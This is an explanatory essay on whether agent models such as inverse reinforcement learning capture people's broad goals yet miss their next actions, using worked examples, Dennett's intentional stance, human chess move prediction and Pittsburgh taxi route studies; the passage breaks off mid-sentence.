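# Whether Agent Models Capture a Person's Broad Goals but Fail to Predict Their Moment-to-Moment Actions

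## Agent models and the three things they can be asked to predict

An agent model explains what a person does in terms of a goal, a set of beliefs and a rule for turning these into actions. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists build such models formally, and most people build them informally whenever they guess what a neighbour is up to. Suppose Ana leaves her office at noon and starts walking. An observer might explain the walk by assuming that she wants a coffee, thinks the café on the square is open and is taking a sensible route there. That explanation is a small agent model. The observer could also describe the walk without goals or beliefs, as a list of turns or as a routine she follows every weekday.

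Agent models may get a person's broad aims right but predict the next action poorly. Their success may also come less from the choices the modeller observed than from the modeller's prior assumptions that people act fairly rationally and want the sorts of things people usually want. Both claims need testing, but they are vague until the parts of the model are defined exactly.

### The parts of the model

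A state, written s, is the situation at one moment. For Ana, it is the street corner where she stands. An action, a, is something she can do there, such as walking one block north. The reward function R assigns each state or action a number that measures how much she wants it. Arriving at the café might get +20 and each block walked −1. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state, including corners Ana never visits.

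Rewards attach to single moments, and a sensible person looks further ahead. The quantity Q(s,a) handles this. It is the total reward Ana can expect if she takes action a in state s and chooses as well as possible from then on:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) max Q(s′,a′)

Here s′ is a possible next state, P(s′ | s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and the sum Σ runs over all possible s′. The max selects the best action a′ available at s′, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

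The planner is the link that the modeller assumes between rewards and beliefs on one side and actions on the other, including any mistakes. A planner that always took the action with the highest Q would never err. People do err, so models of human behaviour mostly use a softer rule, Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s,a))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get probabilities that add up to 1, one computes exp(β Q(s,a)) for every available action and divides each result by the total. β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the best action gets nearly all the probability. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on training AI systems from people's stated preferences, describes this as the standard model of human decision-making and notes that the usual methods use one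 fixed β to represent how noisy people's choices are overall.

The randomness doesn't have to be error, though. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of these models in economics and computer science, Rawat and Rust (2026) derive the same formula for a person who never makes a mistake. Each action has a value the observer can see, plus a bonus that only the person can see, such as shade on one side of the street. If the bonuses follow an extreme value distribution, the choices look exactly like Boltzmann choices to the observer, and more variable bonuses mean a lower β. So a low β can mean that the person chooses carelessly or that the observer knows too little about what affects the person's choices.

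### From actions back to goals

Prediction runs from goals to actions, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) runs the other way. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, treated it as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the requirement that the behaviour be optimal and applied Bayes' rule:

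P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × ∏ P(action | state, R)

The left side is the probability of a reward function R after the observer has seen the actions. P(R) is the prior, the probability the observer gave R beforehand. The sign ∏ means multiplying one factor for each observed step, which is the probability that a person who wants what R describes would take that action in that state. Only the planner can supply those factors. Ramachandran and Amir use the Boltzmann rule, and they explicitly assume that the person is trying to maximise total reward and follows a policy that stays the same over time.

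A modeller can build a lot into the model through the choice of prior. A modeller who knows nothing can spread the probability evenly. For problems with a destination, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that makes low rewards likely almost everywhere and high rewards likely in a few places. A modeller who picks that prior assumes that the person is heading for a destination before observing any of their actions.

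Inverse planning is a closely related method, in which the observer asks which goal would have led a planner to the observed actions. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a paper on teaching robots from a few demonstrations, says that such methods typically consider only a few candidate goals or very simple ones. The example that follows has two candidate goals.

### A café, a library and the next corner

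Suppose the observer knows that Ana is heading for either the café or the library and considers them equally likely. The café is five blocks north and five blocks east of her office, and the library is five blocks south and five east. If she wants the café, a step north or east brings her one block closer, while a step south or west adds two blocks to her trip because she has to walk back. With a reward of −1 per block, no discounting and β at about 1.1, the Boltzmann rule gives north and east a probability of 0.45 each, and south and west 0.05 each. If she wants the library, south and east get 0.45 each, and north and west get 0.05 each.

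Ana walks two blocks north. The probability of her doing this is 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025 if she wants the café and 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 if she wants the library. The first probability is 81 times the second, so the odds shift from even to 81 to 1 in favor of the café, and the observer can now give it a probability of 98.8%.

At the next corner, she has a 0.45 probability of going east, since both destinations lie to the east, and a 0.445 probability of going north. No guess can therefore be right more than 45% of the time. Before she took any step, the best guess was also east, also at 45%. The two observations that made her destination nearly certain did not improve the accuracy of the best guess about her next step.

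Ana's next step is uncertain even though the example gives the model her true probabilities, because she has two equally good ways to make progress. If she never wasted a step, one block north would settle her destination for certain, but her next step would still be equally likely to go either way. There are 252 shortest routes from the office to the café, and knowing where she is going does not favour any of them.

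The observer has still learned something about the next step, since the probability of north rose from 0.25 to 0.445. Next-action accuracy, the share of single actions that a model predicts correctly, does not change because the top guess stayed the same. A log score reflects the difference because it is higher when the model gave more probability to the action that occurred.

### If the café moved

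Besides where Ana will end up and what she will do next, an agent model can be asked to predict what she would do if circumstances changed. An imitation model learns to reproduce actions directly and represents no goal. After enough lunchtimes at the café, it could match the agent model's 45% for north and 45% for east. If the café then moved to the south-west, the imitation model would still predict north and east until new data came in, whereas the agent model would need only the new address to recompute Q and predict south and west. Ramachandran and Amir give this as a reason for inferring a reward.

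For many economists it is the main reason. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world and has seldom changed the rate, so past behaviour reveals little about what a cut would do. Gillingham and other economists used car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then computed how they would behave under different taxes. In their calculations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol was better for most citizens, for revenue and for emissions. No one can check this prediction unless Denmark changes its taxes.

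A prediction of this kind can be no better than the reward it is based on. If Ana actually likes the bench outside the café, a reward for visiting the café fits every recorded lunchtime but fails on the day the owner moves out. Behaviour alone provably does not determine the goal. Wrong assumptions about a person's beliefs can also distort the inferred reward. In an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels to a café that has already closed. A model that assumes this person has full knowledge of the situation infers that they wanted something else, such as a walk, rather than a drink.

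### When a missed action is the model's fault

Nobody knows the true probabilities of a real person's actions, so a low score on next actions may mean that several actions were equally good, as with Ana, or that the agent model is wrong. One way to tell is to give an imitation model the same information. If the imitation model predicts the next action better, the action was more predictable than the agent model's score suggests.

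*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares models of 47 people who drove a simulated car on a three-lane road and scored points for speed. At each moment a driver could change lane to the left or right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. In traffic scenarios that the models had not been trained on, standard inverse reinforcement learning predicted 62.9% of the actions and an imitation model predicted 79.4%.

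Kim and colleagues also let each model drive by itself and compared how often it overtook every car on the road with how often each participant had done so. Consistent with the first claim, the IRL model did slightly better on this measure, with an average error of 0.123 against 0.141 for the imitation model, although it was clearly worse at predicting single actions. But in their other task, in which 52 people crossed a simulated road, the IRL model did worse than the imitation model on both next actions (54.9% against 68.9%) and the rate of successful crossings (an error of 0.280 against 0.190).

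Some of the error came from the planner. Standard IRL assumes that people add up rewards over the whole future. Kim and colleagues used a planner whose foresight is short and varies by situation, and accuracy rose to 71.8% on the highway and 64.7% at the crossing. The inferred rewards stayed fairly close to the old ones, with correlations of about 0.86 and 0.75. Two models can therefore infer similar rewards and still differ by nine or ten percentage points in how accurately they predict the next action. Varying foresight may not explain the whole gain, because the new planner also has more parameters to fit. A version with the same number of parameters, but a mix of foresight that stayed fixed within each episode, reached 67.5% on the highway.

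### Dennett's trader

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the general point long before these experiments. His essay *True Believers* (1981), reprinted in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), describes a strategy for predicting behaviour that he calls the intentional stance. The predictor treats the thing in question as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

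Dennett admits that the strategy is "notoriously unable to predict the exact purchase and sell decisions of stock traders", and it cannot predict the exact words of a politician's speech either. But he argues that one can be very confident of slightly less specific predictions, such as that a given trader will not buy utility shares today, or that the politician will break with his own party and back the unions. He counts the inability to predict the details as "a source of strength".

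Dennett's reason is that a description that leaves out how an action is carried out stays true across many ways of carrying it out. A broker can order 500 shares of General Motors with any number of finger movements and tones of voice, and the market will respond the same way to all of them. This lets the predictor build one forecast on another, and so predict further ahead than would be practicable with physics. Dennett notes that if the US secretary of state announced that he was a paid Soviet agent, anyone could foresee that the president would confer with the cabinet, that the secretary would lose his duties pending an investigation, that reporters would write about it and that readers would send letters to the editor.

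Dennett gives up detail in his predictions, and he can do so at any distance in time, so this is not quite the contrast between long-run aims and next actions. The prediction that the trader will not buy utilities today, for example, is about today. Likewise, at Ana's third step, "she will go north" has a probability of 0.445, while "she will move closer to the café" has a probability of almost 0.9. Some apparent failures to predict the next moment may be failures to predict it in fine detail.

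Coarse predictions are also easier to get right for reasons that have nothing to do with goals. A trader who seldom buys utilities will probably not buy any today, whatever he believes about the market. Dennett gives no success rates, only examples that most readers will find obvious. He does recognise that a prediction can be correct without the attributed goal adding anything. One could credit the lectern in a lecture hall with a desire to stay at the centre of the civilised world and correctly predict that it will stay put, but everyone knew that already. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) reports a related mathematical result. Its framework covers anything that takes inputs and produces outputs in steps, and every such system has some interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs, if only a trivial one. Because some goal will always fit, a proposed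 goal is useful only if it improves on predictions made without it.

Dennett's essay also bears on the second claim, because his predictor assumes most of what it attributes to a person before observing that person. The predictor starts from perfect rationality and revises downward as needed. The basic desires come from a standard list (survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation, entertainment), and the beliefs are whatever relevant truths the person has had a chance to learn. Similarly, two steps north were enough to give Ana's café a probability of 98.8% only because the observer had already narrowed the possible destinations to two and assumed that a walker was nine times as likely to take a given useful direction as a given useless one. If the list had also included a bank and a bakery to the north, the same two steps would not have settled where Ana was going.

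To evaluate any agent model of a person, we therefore need to ask how well it predicts the outcome, the next action and the behaviour under changed circumstances, each compared with what we could predict without a goal. We also need to ask what the modeller assumed about goals, beliefs and the planner before the first observation.

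## Chess: the goal is known and the move is still hard to predict

The rules of chess supply the goal, and both players can see the whole board. Someone who models a chess player therefore has little to guess about rewards or beliefs. A win is worth 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, and anyone can check which position a legal move leads to. If the model then predicts the wrong move, the fault lies almost entirely with the planner. (It isn't quite entirely, because some people would rather launch a wild attack than win a dull game.)

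Assuming that the player plans perfectly wouldn't be enough to predict the move. If both sides play flawlessly, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss for the player to move, so Q can take only three values. In a drawn position, every move that keeps the draw has the same Q, and a perfect planner has no reason to prefer one to another. There may be a dozen such moves, compared with the two equally good streets at Ana's corner. In practice nobody can compute Q for most positions, so people pick the move that looks most promising to them, and a model has to predict that judgement.

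### Kasparov and the drive to the airport

*Belief in Intelligence* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2008) is a short essay on what it means to call someone a good planner. Yudkowsky imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, playing a weaker grandmaster, Mr. G. He doesn't know what moves Kasparov would make. He can only guess at the best move from his own modest knowledge of the game, so in any given position he would guess the same move for both men. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is a prediction that the game will end in one of the enormous number of positions that count as wins for Kasparov. The surer he is of Kasparov's superiority, the more probability he puts on that outcome.

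His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the friend will go at each junction, but he is confident enough of reaching the airport to get into the car. He would make the same forecast if the friend lived in another part of town and took completely different turns. He has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there and knows the city.

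The condition about ability matters a great deal in the chess example. Mr. G wants to win just as much as Kasparov does, so their goals say nothing about which of them will. The forecast comes from knowing that one planner is better than the other, and an observer can learn that from a list of past results without thinking about goals at all. Chess ratings work this way. A player's rating rises with wins and falls with losses, and under the standard Elo formula the share of points a player can expect is

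1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. An advantage of 200 points gives an expected share of 0.76. With no advantage the share is 0.5, and the result of the game is wide open even though both players' aims are perfectly clear.

### Why a run of coin tosses is different

A fair coin seems to weaken Yudkowsky's argument. It has no goal and nobody can predict a single toss, yet in 1,000 tosses the number of heads will fall between 469 and 531 about 95% of the time. Perhaps predictable results from unpredictable steps are just a statistical effect, unrelated to Kasparov's wish to win.

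The coin forecast, however, is calculated from forecasts for single tosses. If each toss has a one-half probability of heads and the tosses don't affect one another, the share of heads will probably be close to half, because deviations in either direction mostly cancel. Yudkowsky can't have reached his chess forecast this way. His move forecasts for Kasparov and Mr. G are identical in every position, so if he used them to simulate a long series of games, each man would win equally often. His belief that Kasparov will win contains information that his move forecasts lack.

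The cases also differ when something interferes. If the first 20 tosses all land heads, the coin doesn't produce extra tails to make up for them, and the expected total rises from 500 to 510. A ball in a pinball machine reliably ends up in the drain at the bottom, but if someone boards up the drain, the ball's path won't adjust to get around the boards. If a closed road forces the driver to turn left, his later turns change so that he still reaches the airport. Knowing the goal helps an observer predict in cases like the driver's, where obstacles change the steps but not the result.

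A thermostat also passes this test. It keeps a room at 20°C, but someone who doesn't know the weather and the number of guests can't predict when the heating will come on. So the test identifies anything that corrects its own course, whether or not it is clever. The contrast with the coin also depends on how much the observer knows. Someone who had the true policies of both players, meaning the probability of every move in every position, could simulate thousands of games and find that Kasparov wins most of them, without referring to what he wants. Since nobody has those policies, observers use the goal and the rating instead, which are easier to obtain but leave the moves unpredicted.

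### Strong engines and human moves

A chess engine is close to a pure agent model because it searches for the move that best serves one goal, winning. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested how well engines predict people's moves. They took 10,000 games from each of nine rating bands between 1100 and 1900 on Lichess, a free website where the average rating was then about 1500. They excluded the first ten moves of each game (counting each side's move separately), since many players memorize openings, and moves by players with less than 30 seconds left. This left about 500,000 positions per band.

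The researchers tested two families of chess engine. Stockfish searches through possible continuations and, at the time, scored the resulting positions by rules that human experts had written. The researchers limited its search to different depths, from 1 to 15 moves. Leela uses a neural network that learned chess by playing against itself, and they tested versions from different stages of its training. They then used Leela's network design to train nine new networks on human games, one for each rating band. Each network trained on 12 million games to predict the move the person had played, given the position and the 12 moves before it. They called the result Maia, an imitation model that examines no future positions when it predicts.

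| Model | Rating band it predicted best | Human moves matched in that band |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela, version rated 2700 on its own scale | 1400 | 40.2% |
| Leela, version rated 3200 on its own scale | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia, trained on 1100 players | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia, trained on 1500 players | 1700 | 52.2% |
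| Maia, trained on 1900 players | 1900 | 52.9% |

Each Maia network predicted moves best for players near the rating it had trained on and got steadily worse further away. The network for players rated 1900 matched only 46% of the moves of players rated 1100. Every version of Stockfish matched strong players more often than weak ones, including the shallow versions that websites offer to beginners as opponents. The 2700 version of Leela matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

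A better player can be a worse predictor because people often miss the best move. Suppose that in some position 60% of club players recapture a piece, while 15% play a stronger move whose benefit appears only several moves later. An engine that picks the stronger move would be right for 15% of the players, while a much weaker model that picks the recapture would be right for 60%. Engines still match about 40% of human moves because in many positions the best move is also the obvious one. All the models became more accurate as the gap in quality between the best and second-best moves grew.

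Weakening the engine doesn't solve the problem, as the drop from depth 15 to depth 5 in the table shows. An engine with a depth limit misses everything beyond the limit and very little within it, while people overlook things right in front of them and sometimes calculate a single line many moves ahead. A weakened engine can therefore win about as often as a club player while making quite different mistakes. It matches the player's results but not their moves, which is the pattern the first claim about agent models describes. Maia predicted human moves of almost every quality better than Leela did, including blunders.

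In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) later ran several models on the full set of 11.3 million positions from the Maia study. A recent Leela network, far stronger than those of 2020, matched 43.1% of the human moves. The original Maia matched 51.2%, and Allie, a newer imitation model, matched 57.2%. These figures are relevant to the second claim, that agent models owe their success mostly to what the modeller assumes. Leela trains by self-play, so its 43% comes from assuming that people play to win and play well. A random guess among 20 or more legal moves would be right at most 5% of the time. Training on a huge number of human games added another 14 points.

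### How far a player looks ahead

A modeller could also keep the goal and improve the planner. Under the Boltzmann rule, which adds noise to a perfect planner's choices, the probability of a move depends only on how good the move is. Two equally good moves are therefore equally likely, even when any beginner can see one of them and the other works only because of a quiet move six turns later.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, replace the noise with a limit on search. They assume that a person thinks by means of a procedure that can stop at any point and return its best answer so far. The budget, b, is the number of steps before it stops. Nobody can observe the budget, so the model averages over the possible ones:

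P(a | s) = Σ P(b | group) × P(a | s, b)

Here P(b | group) is the probability that a player from a group, such as a rating band, has budget b. P(a | s, b) is the probability of choosing action a in state s after b steps of search. Fitting the model means finding the distribution of budgets that makes the observed moves most probable. This takes little compute, because a search that runs to the largest budget passes through all the smaller ones.

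They first tested the method on simulated figures in mazes, after setting the figures' budgets themselves. It predicted 44% of the figures' next steps, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. The test conditions were ideal, because the figures searched in the way the method assumes.

For chess they used Monte Carlo tree search, the method Leela uses, which explores possible continuations and spends more steps on moves that have looked good so far. A network trained on about 6 million human moves provided the initial move probabilities for each position and an estimate of who was winning. They then fitted the search budgets to a separate set of about 75,000 moves. The network alone predicted 42.06% of the moves. Adding search with a fixed budget of 100 steps raised accuracy to 43.64%, and inferring a budget for each rating band raised it to 44.17%. An alternative model, which instead varied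 by rating band how much weight the network's initial probabilities got relative to the search, predicted 43.77%.

The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game, as one would expect if they measure how much people calculate. The model's account of how the groups of players differ is therefore believable, but using the inferred budgets instead of a fixed one improved its predictions by only about half a percentage point.

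It is a little surprising that search helped here, because McIlroy-Young and colleagues had found that adding even a short search to Maia lowered its move-prediction accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Jacob and colleagues multiply the search result by the imitation network's original probability for the move, so search can correct the network's prediction but can't easily override it. This may explain why search helped.

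### What the best models still miss

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, the most accurate general model of human chess moves so far. It was trained on Lichess blitz games, in which each player has a few minutes for the whole game. Maia-3 was tested on 884,049 positions collected for another model, Allie, in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024), and it predicted 57.1% of the moves. On the same positions, the best version of Allie predicted 55.9%, the original Maia 51.6%, and GPT-3.5, a general language model not built for chess, 53.7%. Six years of work on these models have added 5.5 percentage points, and about 43% of moves remain unpredicted. Maia-3 can still predict the next move more reliably than anyone can predict the winner of a game between equally rated players.

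Much of the recent progress has come from information that wouldn't help predict a perfect player's moves. Apart from a few rules about repetition and castling, the current position contains everything that matters for winning. But Monroe and colleagues found that accuracy rose substantially when they also gave the model the seven previous positions, and that adding more didn't raise it further. *Otter* (Tarun Kumar S, 2026) tested a smaller network on longer games. Without move history or the clock, the network predicted about 47.6% of moves. Adding the last 20 moves raised this to about 52.9%, and adding the time control and remaining clock time raised it to 55.2%. These gains suggest that people follow plans and habits from earlier in the game and choose differently when time is short. The figures come from the author's own test games, so they don't show how Otter would compare with Maia-3.

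The five moves that the same network rated most likely included the player's actual move 91% of the time. As with Dennett's trader, a less specific prediction is much more likely to be right.

Adding explicit calculation to a model improves its move predictions only slightly for most players, but more for the very best. Allie's best version searches longer in positions where it predicts a person would think longer, which is similar to inferring a budget, and this raised its accuracy from 55.7% to 55.9%. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) took the 16 moves that Maia-3 rated most likely, scored them with Stockfish, and trained a small network to adjust Maia-3's probabilities using those scores. For blitz players rated above 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. The scores helped most where the move Maia-3 rated most likely had a tactical refutation and the player avoided it.

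The test data contained only 105 players at that level, but other results from Carlson support the same conclusion. Of two smaller models that differed only in whether they received engine scores, the one that received them had a better log score, by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, 5.1% for those rated 2900 to 3000 and 9.6% for those above 3000. A similar experiment in the board game Go found an improvement of about 2% for professionals and practically none for strong amateurs. The improvement was about as large for professional games from 2014 and 2015, before players could study with superhuman Go programs, as for games from 2025, which makes it unlikely that the professionals were just repeating moves they had memorised from engines. An explicit goal and a search for moves that serve it therefore do improve next-move predictions when the person being modelled calculates that well.

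Knowing who is playing also helps a little. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) adapted a general model to individual players and gained more than 1.9 percentage points from 20 games by each. With far more games per player, the gain was only a little over 2.5 points.

Some of the remaining misses may be unavoidable. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) objects that move accuracy ignores the natural variability of human decisions. Even a model with Ana's true probabilities could not predict her next step with certainty, and the same may hold for many chess moves. The models do spread probability across several moves. In Siu and Istead's tests on the Maia positions, Allie's top guess was right 57% of the time, and Allie gave the move actually played an average probability of only 0.45. But adding move history, the clock and the player's identity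 improved predictions, so at least some of what looked like chance was missing information.

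## Taxi drivers and pedestrians: destinations, routes and next steps

A taxi driver's goal changes with every passenger, whereas the rules of chess fix the goal for every player. Drivers also have route preferences, such as staying on the highway or avoiding sharp left turns, which a modeller has to learn from recorded trips. The model can then predict the driver's next turn, the whole route or the destination, if it isn't already known.

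*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) developed a method for this and tested it on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh.

### From road features to route probabilities

The method describes each stretch of road by a list of numbers, its features. The Pittsburgh model had 22 of them. They recorded how many miles of each road type, speed category and lane category a route contained, and how often the driver went straight on, turned left or right, or made a hard left or right. Adding up the features of every stretch along a path gives the features of the path, f. Its reward is a weighted sum:

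reward(path) = θ · f = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + … + θ₂₂f₂₂

Each weight in θ is the value of one more mile or turn of a particular kind. Most weights are negative in practice, because driving takes time and effort. Ziebart and colleagues assume that the weights don't depend on the destination, so trips to the airport and to the hospital both help to estimate them.

The modeller wants a probability for every path, and the first requirement is that the model's average trip has the same features as the drivers' average trip, f̃:

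Σ P(path) f(path) = f̃

If a driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month, the model should do the same on average when it makes the same journeys. If the driver's reward really is a weighted sum of these features, the model's routes are then worth as much to the driver, on average, as the driver's own, even when the two take different routes. This result expresses the first claim about agent models mathematically.

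Too many distributions over paths match the averages, though. A model could match them by avoiding the interstate on every trip but one and driving in circles for 136 miles on that trip. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a companion paper about the same drivers, uses this example to explain why it adds a second requirement. Among all the distributions that match the averages, it chooses the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P(path) log P(path). Entropy is highest when probability is spread as evenly as possible, so the model makes some paths more likely than others only as far as matching the data requires.

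The formula for the probabilities follows from these requirements. To maximise the entropy, one attaches a multiplier to each constraint (θ for the features and λ for the rule that probabilities add up to 1) and sets the derivative with respect to each P(path) to zero:

−log P(path) − 1 + θ · f(path) + λ = 0

Solving for P(path) gives

P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all the paths the driver could take. The multipliers turn out to be the reward weights. Two paths with equal rewards get equal probability, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. (This version applies when a driver who chooses a street is sure to end up on it. If actions have uncertain results, the method needs an approximation.)

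It remains to find θ. The best weights are those that make the recorded trips most probable, and the direction in which to move them is simple to state:

change in θ ∝ f̃ − Σ P(path) f(path)

The weight for highway miles goes up if the drivers used more highway than the model predicts, and down if they used less. The updates stop when the expected features equal the observed ones. On a road map, the log probability of the trips has no local maxima below the global maximum, so this search can't get stuck at one.

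### One update on two routes

Suppose drivers going from the station to the stadium can take either 4 miles of highway or 3 miles of local streets, and 8 out of 10 take the highway. The average trip then has 3.2 highway miles and 0.6 local miles. The modeller starts by setting the reward for every mile at −0.5. The highway route has a total reward of −2 and the local route −1.5, so the model gives the highway route a probability of only 38%, and its average trip has 1.51 highway miles and 1.87 local miles.

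Observed mileage is 1.69 miles higher than expected on highways and 1.27 miles lower on local streets. With a step size of 0.1, the highway weight rises by 0.169 and the local weight falls by 0.127.

| | Highway weight | Local weight | Probability of the highway route | Expected highway miles | Expected local miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.50 | −0.50 | 38% | 1.51 | 1.87 |
| After one update | −0.33 | −0.63 | 64% | 2.54 | 1.09 |
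| After many updates | −0.20 | −0.73 | 80% | 3.20 | 0.60 |

The final weights fit the data perfectly, but so do others. A modeller who starts at −1 per mile ends up at −0.62 for highway and −1.29 for local streets, which also gives the highway route a probability of 80%. The two sets' predictions differ for other trips. If a driver elsewhere can choose between 3 miles of highway and 1 mile of local streets, the first set gives the highway a probability of 53% and the second gives it 36%. Data on trips between many different places would remove most of this difference, because each pair of routes constrains the weights in a different way.

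A real city has far too many paths to list. Ziebart and colleagues' map had over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 possible moves between them. Their algorithm therefore works backwards from the destination and computes, for each segment, the combined weight of all the ways to finish the trip from there:

Z(s) = Σ exp(reward(a)) Z(s′)

The sum covers every available move a, and s′ is the segment that a leads to. The probability of a turn is its term in the sum divided by Z(s). A pass in the other direction gives the model's expected number of visits to each segment, which is all the update needs.

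This model differs slightly from the Boltzmann rule that Ramachandran and Amir used, which compares only the best continuation after each action. If three equally good routes lead to the same place and two of them share their first street, a driver who follows the Boltzmann rule at each corner takes the separate route half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. Maximum entropy IRL compares whole routes, so it gives each a probability of one third, regardless of how many junctions the route passes.

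### How much of a route the model gets right

Ziebart and colleagues recorded 25 Yellow Cab drivers for 12 weeks, over more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They used stops to divide the GPS records into about 13,000 trips, then discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too cyclic. Excluding the cyclic trips probably helps an agent model that assumes people travel efficiently to a destination, because a driver who circles the block looking for passengers has a goal that doesn't fit that assumption.

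The first paper trained its models on 20% of the remaining trips and tested them on 7,403 others. The companion paper trained on 80% and added more to the maximum entropy model, including the time of day, traffic reports and a separate cost for every road segment. Both papers gave the model the start and end of each trip and had it predict the route between them.

| Paper and model | Average share of the distance predicted correctly | Routes at least 90% correct |
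|---|---|---|
| *Maximum Entropy IRL*: fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| *Maximum Entropy IRL*: maximum margin planning, an earlier IRL method | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| *Maximum Entropy IRL*: Boltzmann rule at each turn | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| *Maximum Entropy IRL*: maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |
| *Navigate Like a Cabbie*: counts of past turns | 62.5% | 30.1% |
| *Navigate Like a Cabbie*: fastest route | 72.5% | 44.0% |
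| *Navigate Like a Cabbie*: maximum entropy | 82.6% | 61.0% |

The fastest-route model was not trained on the drivers' routes. It used a road map, estimated speeds, and the assumption that drivers want to arrive soon and know how to. The turn-counting model learned from the drivers' turns and predicted the most common sequence that connected the two ends of the trip, without accounting for what makes a road attractive. The fastest-route model did better by 14 percentage points on the stricter measure. Ziebart and colleagues attribute the turn-counting model's weaker result to a shortage of examples, since many corners appear only a few times in the records and a count of past turns can't be carried over to a new corner.

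This supports the second claim, that agent models depend more on assumed rationality than on observed choices. But learning the drivers' preferences from their choices still raised the share of well-predicted routes from 44% to 61%. The distance measure understates this contribution because two sensible routes between the same places often share their first and last streets.

People choose routes differently, which helps explain the remaining misses. The researchers showed 21 students who drove regularly in the city a map with seven ways to make a familiar trip. In each of six situations, such as the morning rush hour or after snowfall, at most eight students chose the same route. Fifteen of the 21 changed their route depending on the situation. Among commercial map services, Google and Microsoft recommended one route, MapQuest another and Yahoo a third. An earlier study of 102 drivers found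 that only 35% of their 2,517 routes were the fastest according to a popular route planner.

### The next turn was the easy part

The companion paper also tested 55,725 single decisions at junctions where the driver had more than one option. The maximum entropy model, which was again given the destination, predicted 93.2% of them. Random guessing would have got 46.4%, and the best turn-counting model, which used the roads the driver had just taken but not the destination, got 86.2%. The agent model therefore made about half as many mistakes as the turn-counting model. It also had a better log score, giving the driver's actual choice a typical probability of 0.82, compared with 0.73 for the turn-counting model.

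This seems to contradict the first claim. The next action was more predictable than the whole route, and an agent model predicted it better than a model without goals. Ana had many equally good routes through her grid of identical streets, but Pittsburgh's highways, alleys and awkward left turns mean that two routes are seldom equally good. Knowing the destination is therefore often enough to predict which way a sensible driver will go.

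The score is high partly because drivers mostly go straight on. A counting model that used only the current road was already right 85.8% of the time. The withheld trips seem to have had about 30 decisions each, so even a model that is right 93.2% of the time makes about two mistakes per trip. If the mistakes were independent, it would predict only 12% of trips without an error.

Knowing the destination helped only a model that could plan. Ziebart and colleagues also gave the counting model the destination, by dividing the map into a grid and counting turns separately for each destination square. Its accuracy fell from 85.8% with a single square to 78.6% with a 40 by 40 grid and 59.3% with a 2,000 by 2,000 grid, because fewer past trips had ended in each square as the grid got finer. The agent model didn't need a past trip to the same address, because it could compute which turns led there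 efficiently.

Even so, the goal left out something that mattered for the next turn. Ratliff, Ziebart and colleagues (2009), in *Inverse Optimal Heuristic Control for Imitation Learning*, combined a planner with direct clues about the next action. In their model the probability of an action depends on two costs:

P(a | o) ∝ exp(−direct cost(o,a) − planned cost(o,a))

Here o is what the modeller can observe at that moment. The planned cost covers the action and the lowest-cost route from there to the destination, as in ordinary IRL. The direct cost comes from features that an imitation model would use. For the taxis, the only two features were whether the driver had already used this road on this trip and whether the road led to a junction the driver had already passed. Adding them raised turn accuracy from 88.8% to 90.8% in a basic model, and from 89.9% to 91.9% in a model with a separate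 cost for each road.

A planner whose state includes only the current road and the destination can't use such clues, because the state doesn't record how the driver got there. Adding the last few roads to the state would help, much as including earlier moves helped chess models, but it makes planning much harder. Ratliff and colleagues' map has 315,704 states with one road of history and over 23 million with five.

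None of these tests compares the agent model with a strong imitation model. The counting models of 2008 were crude, and Kim and colleagues' results on simulated driving tasks show that a better imitation model can reverse the ranking.

### Guessing where the taxi is going

With an unknown destination, the model has to reason back from the part of the trip it has seen. It does so with Bayes' rule. If a taxi has driven from A to B, then

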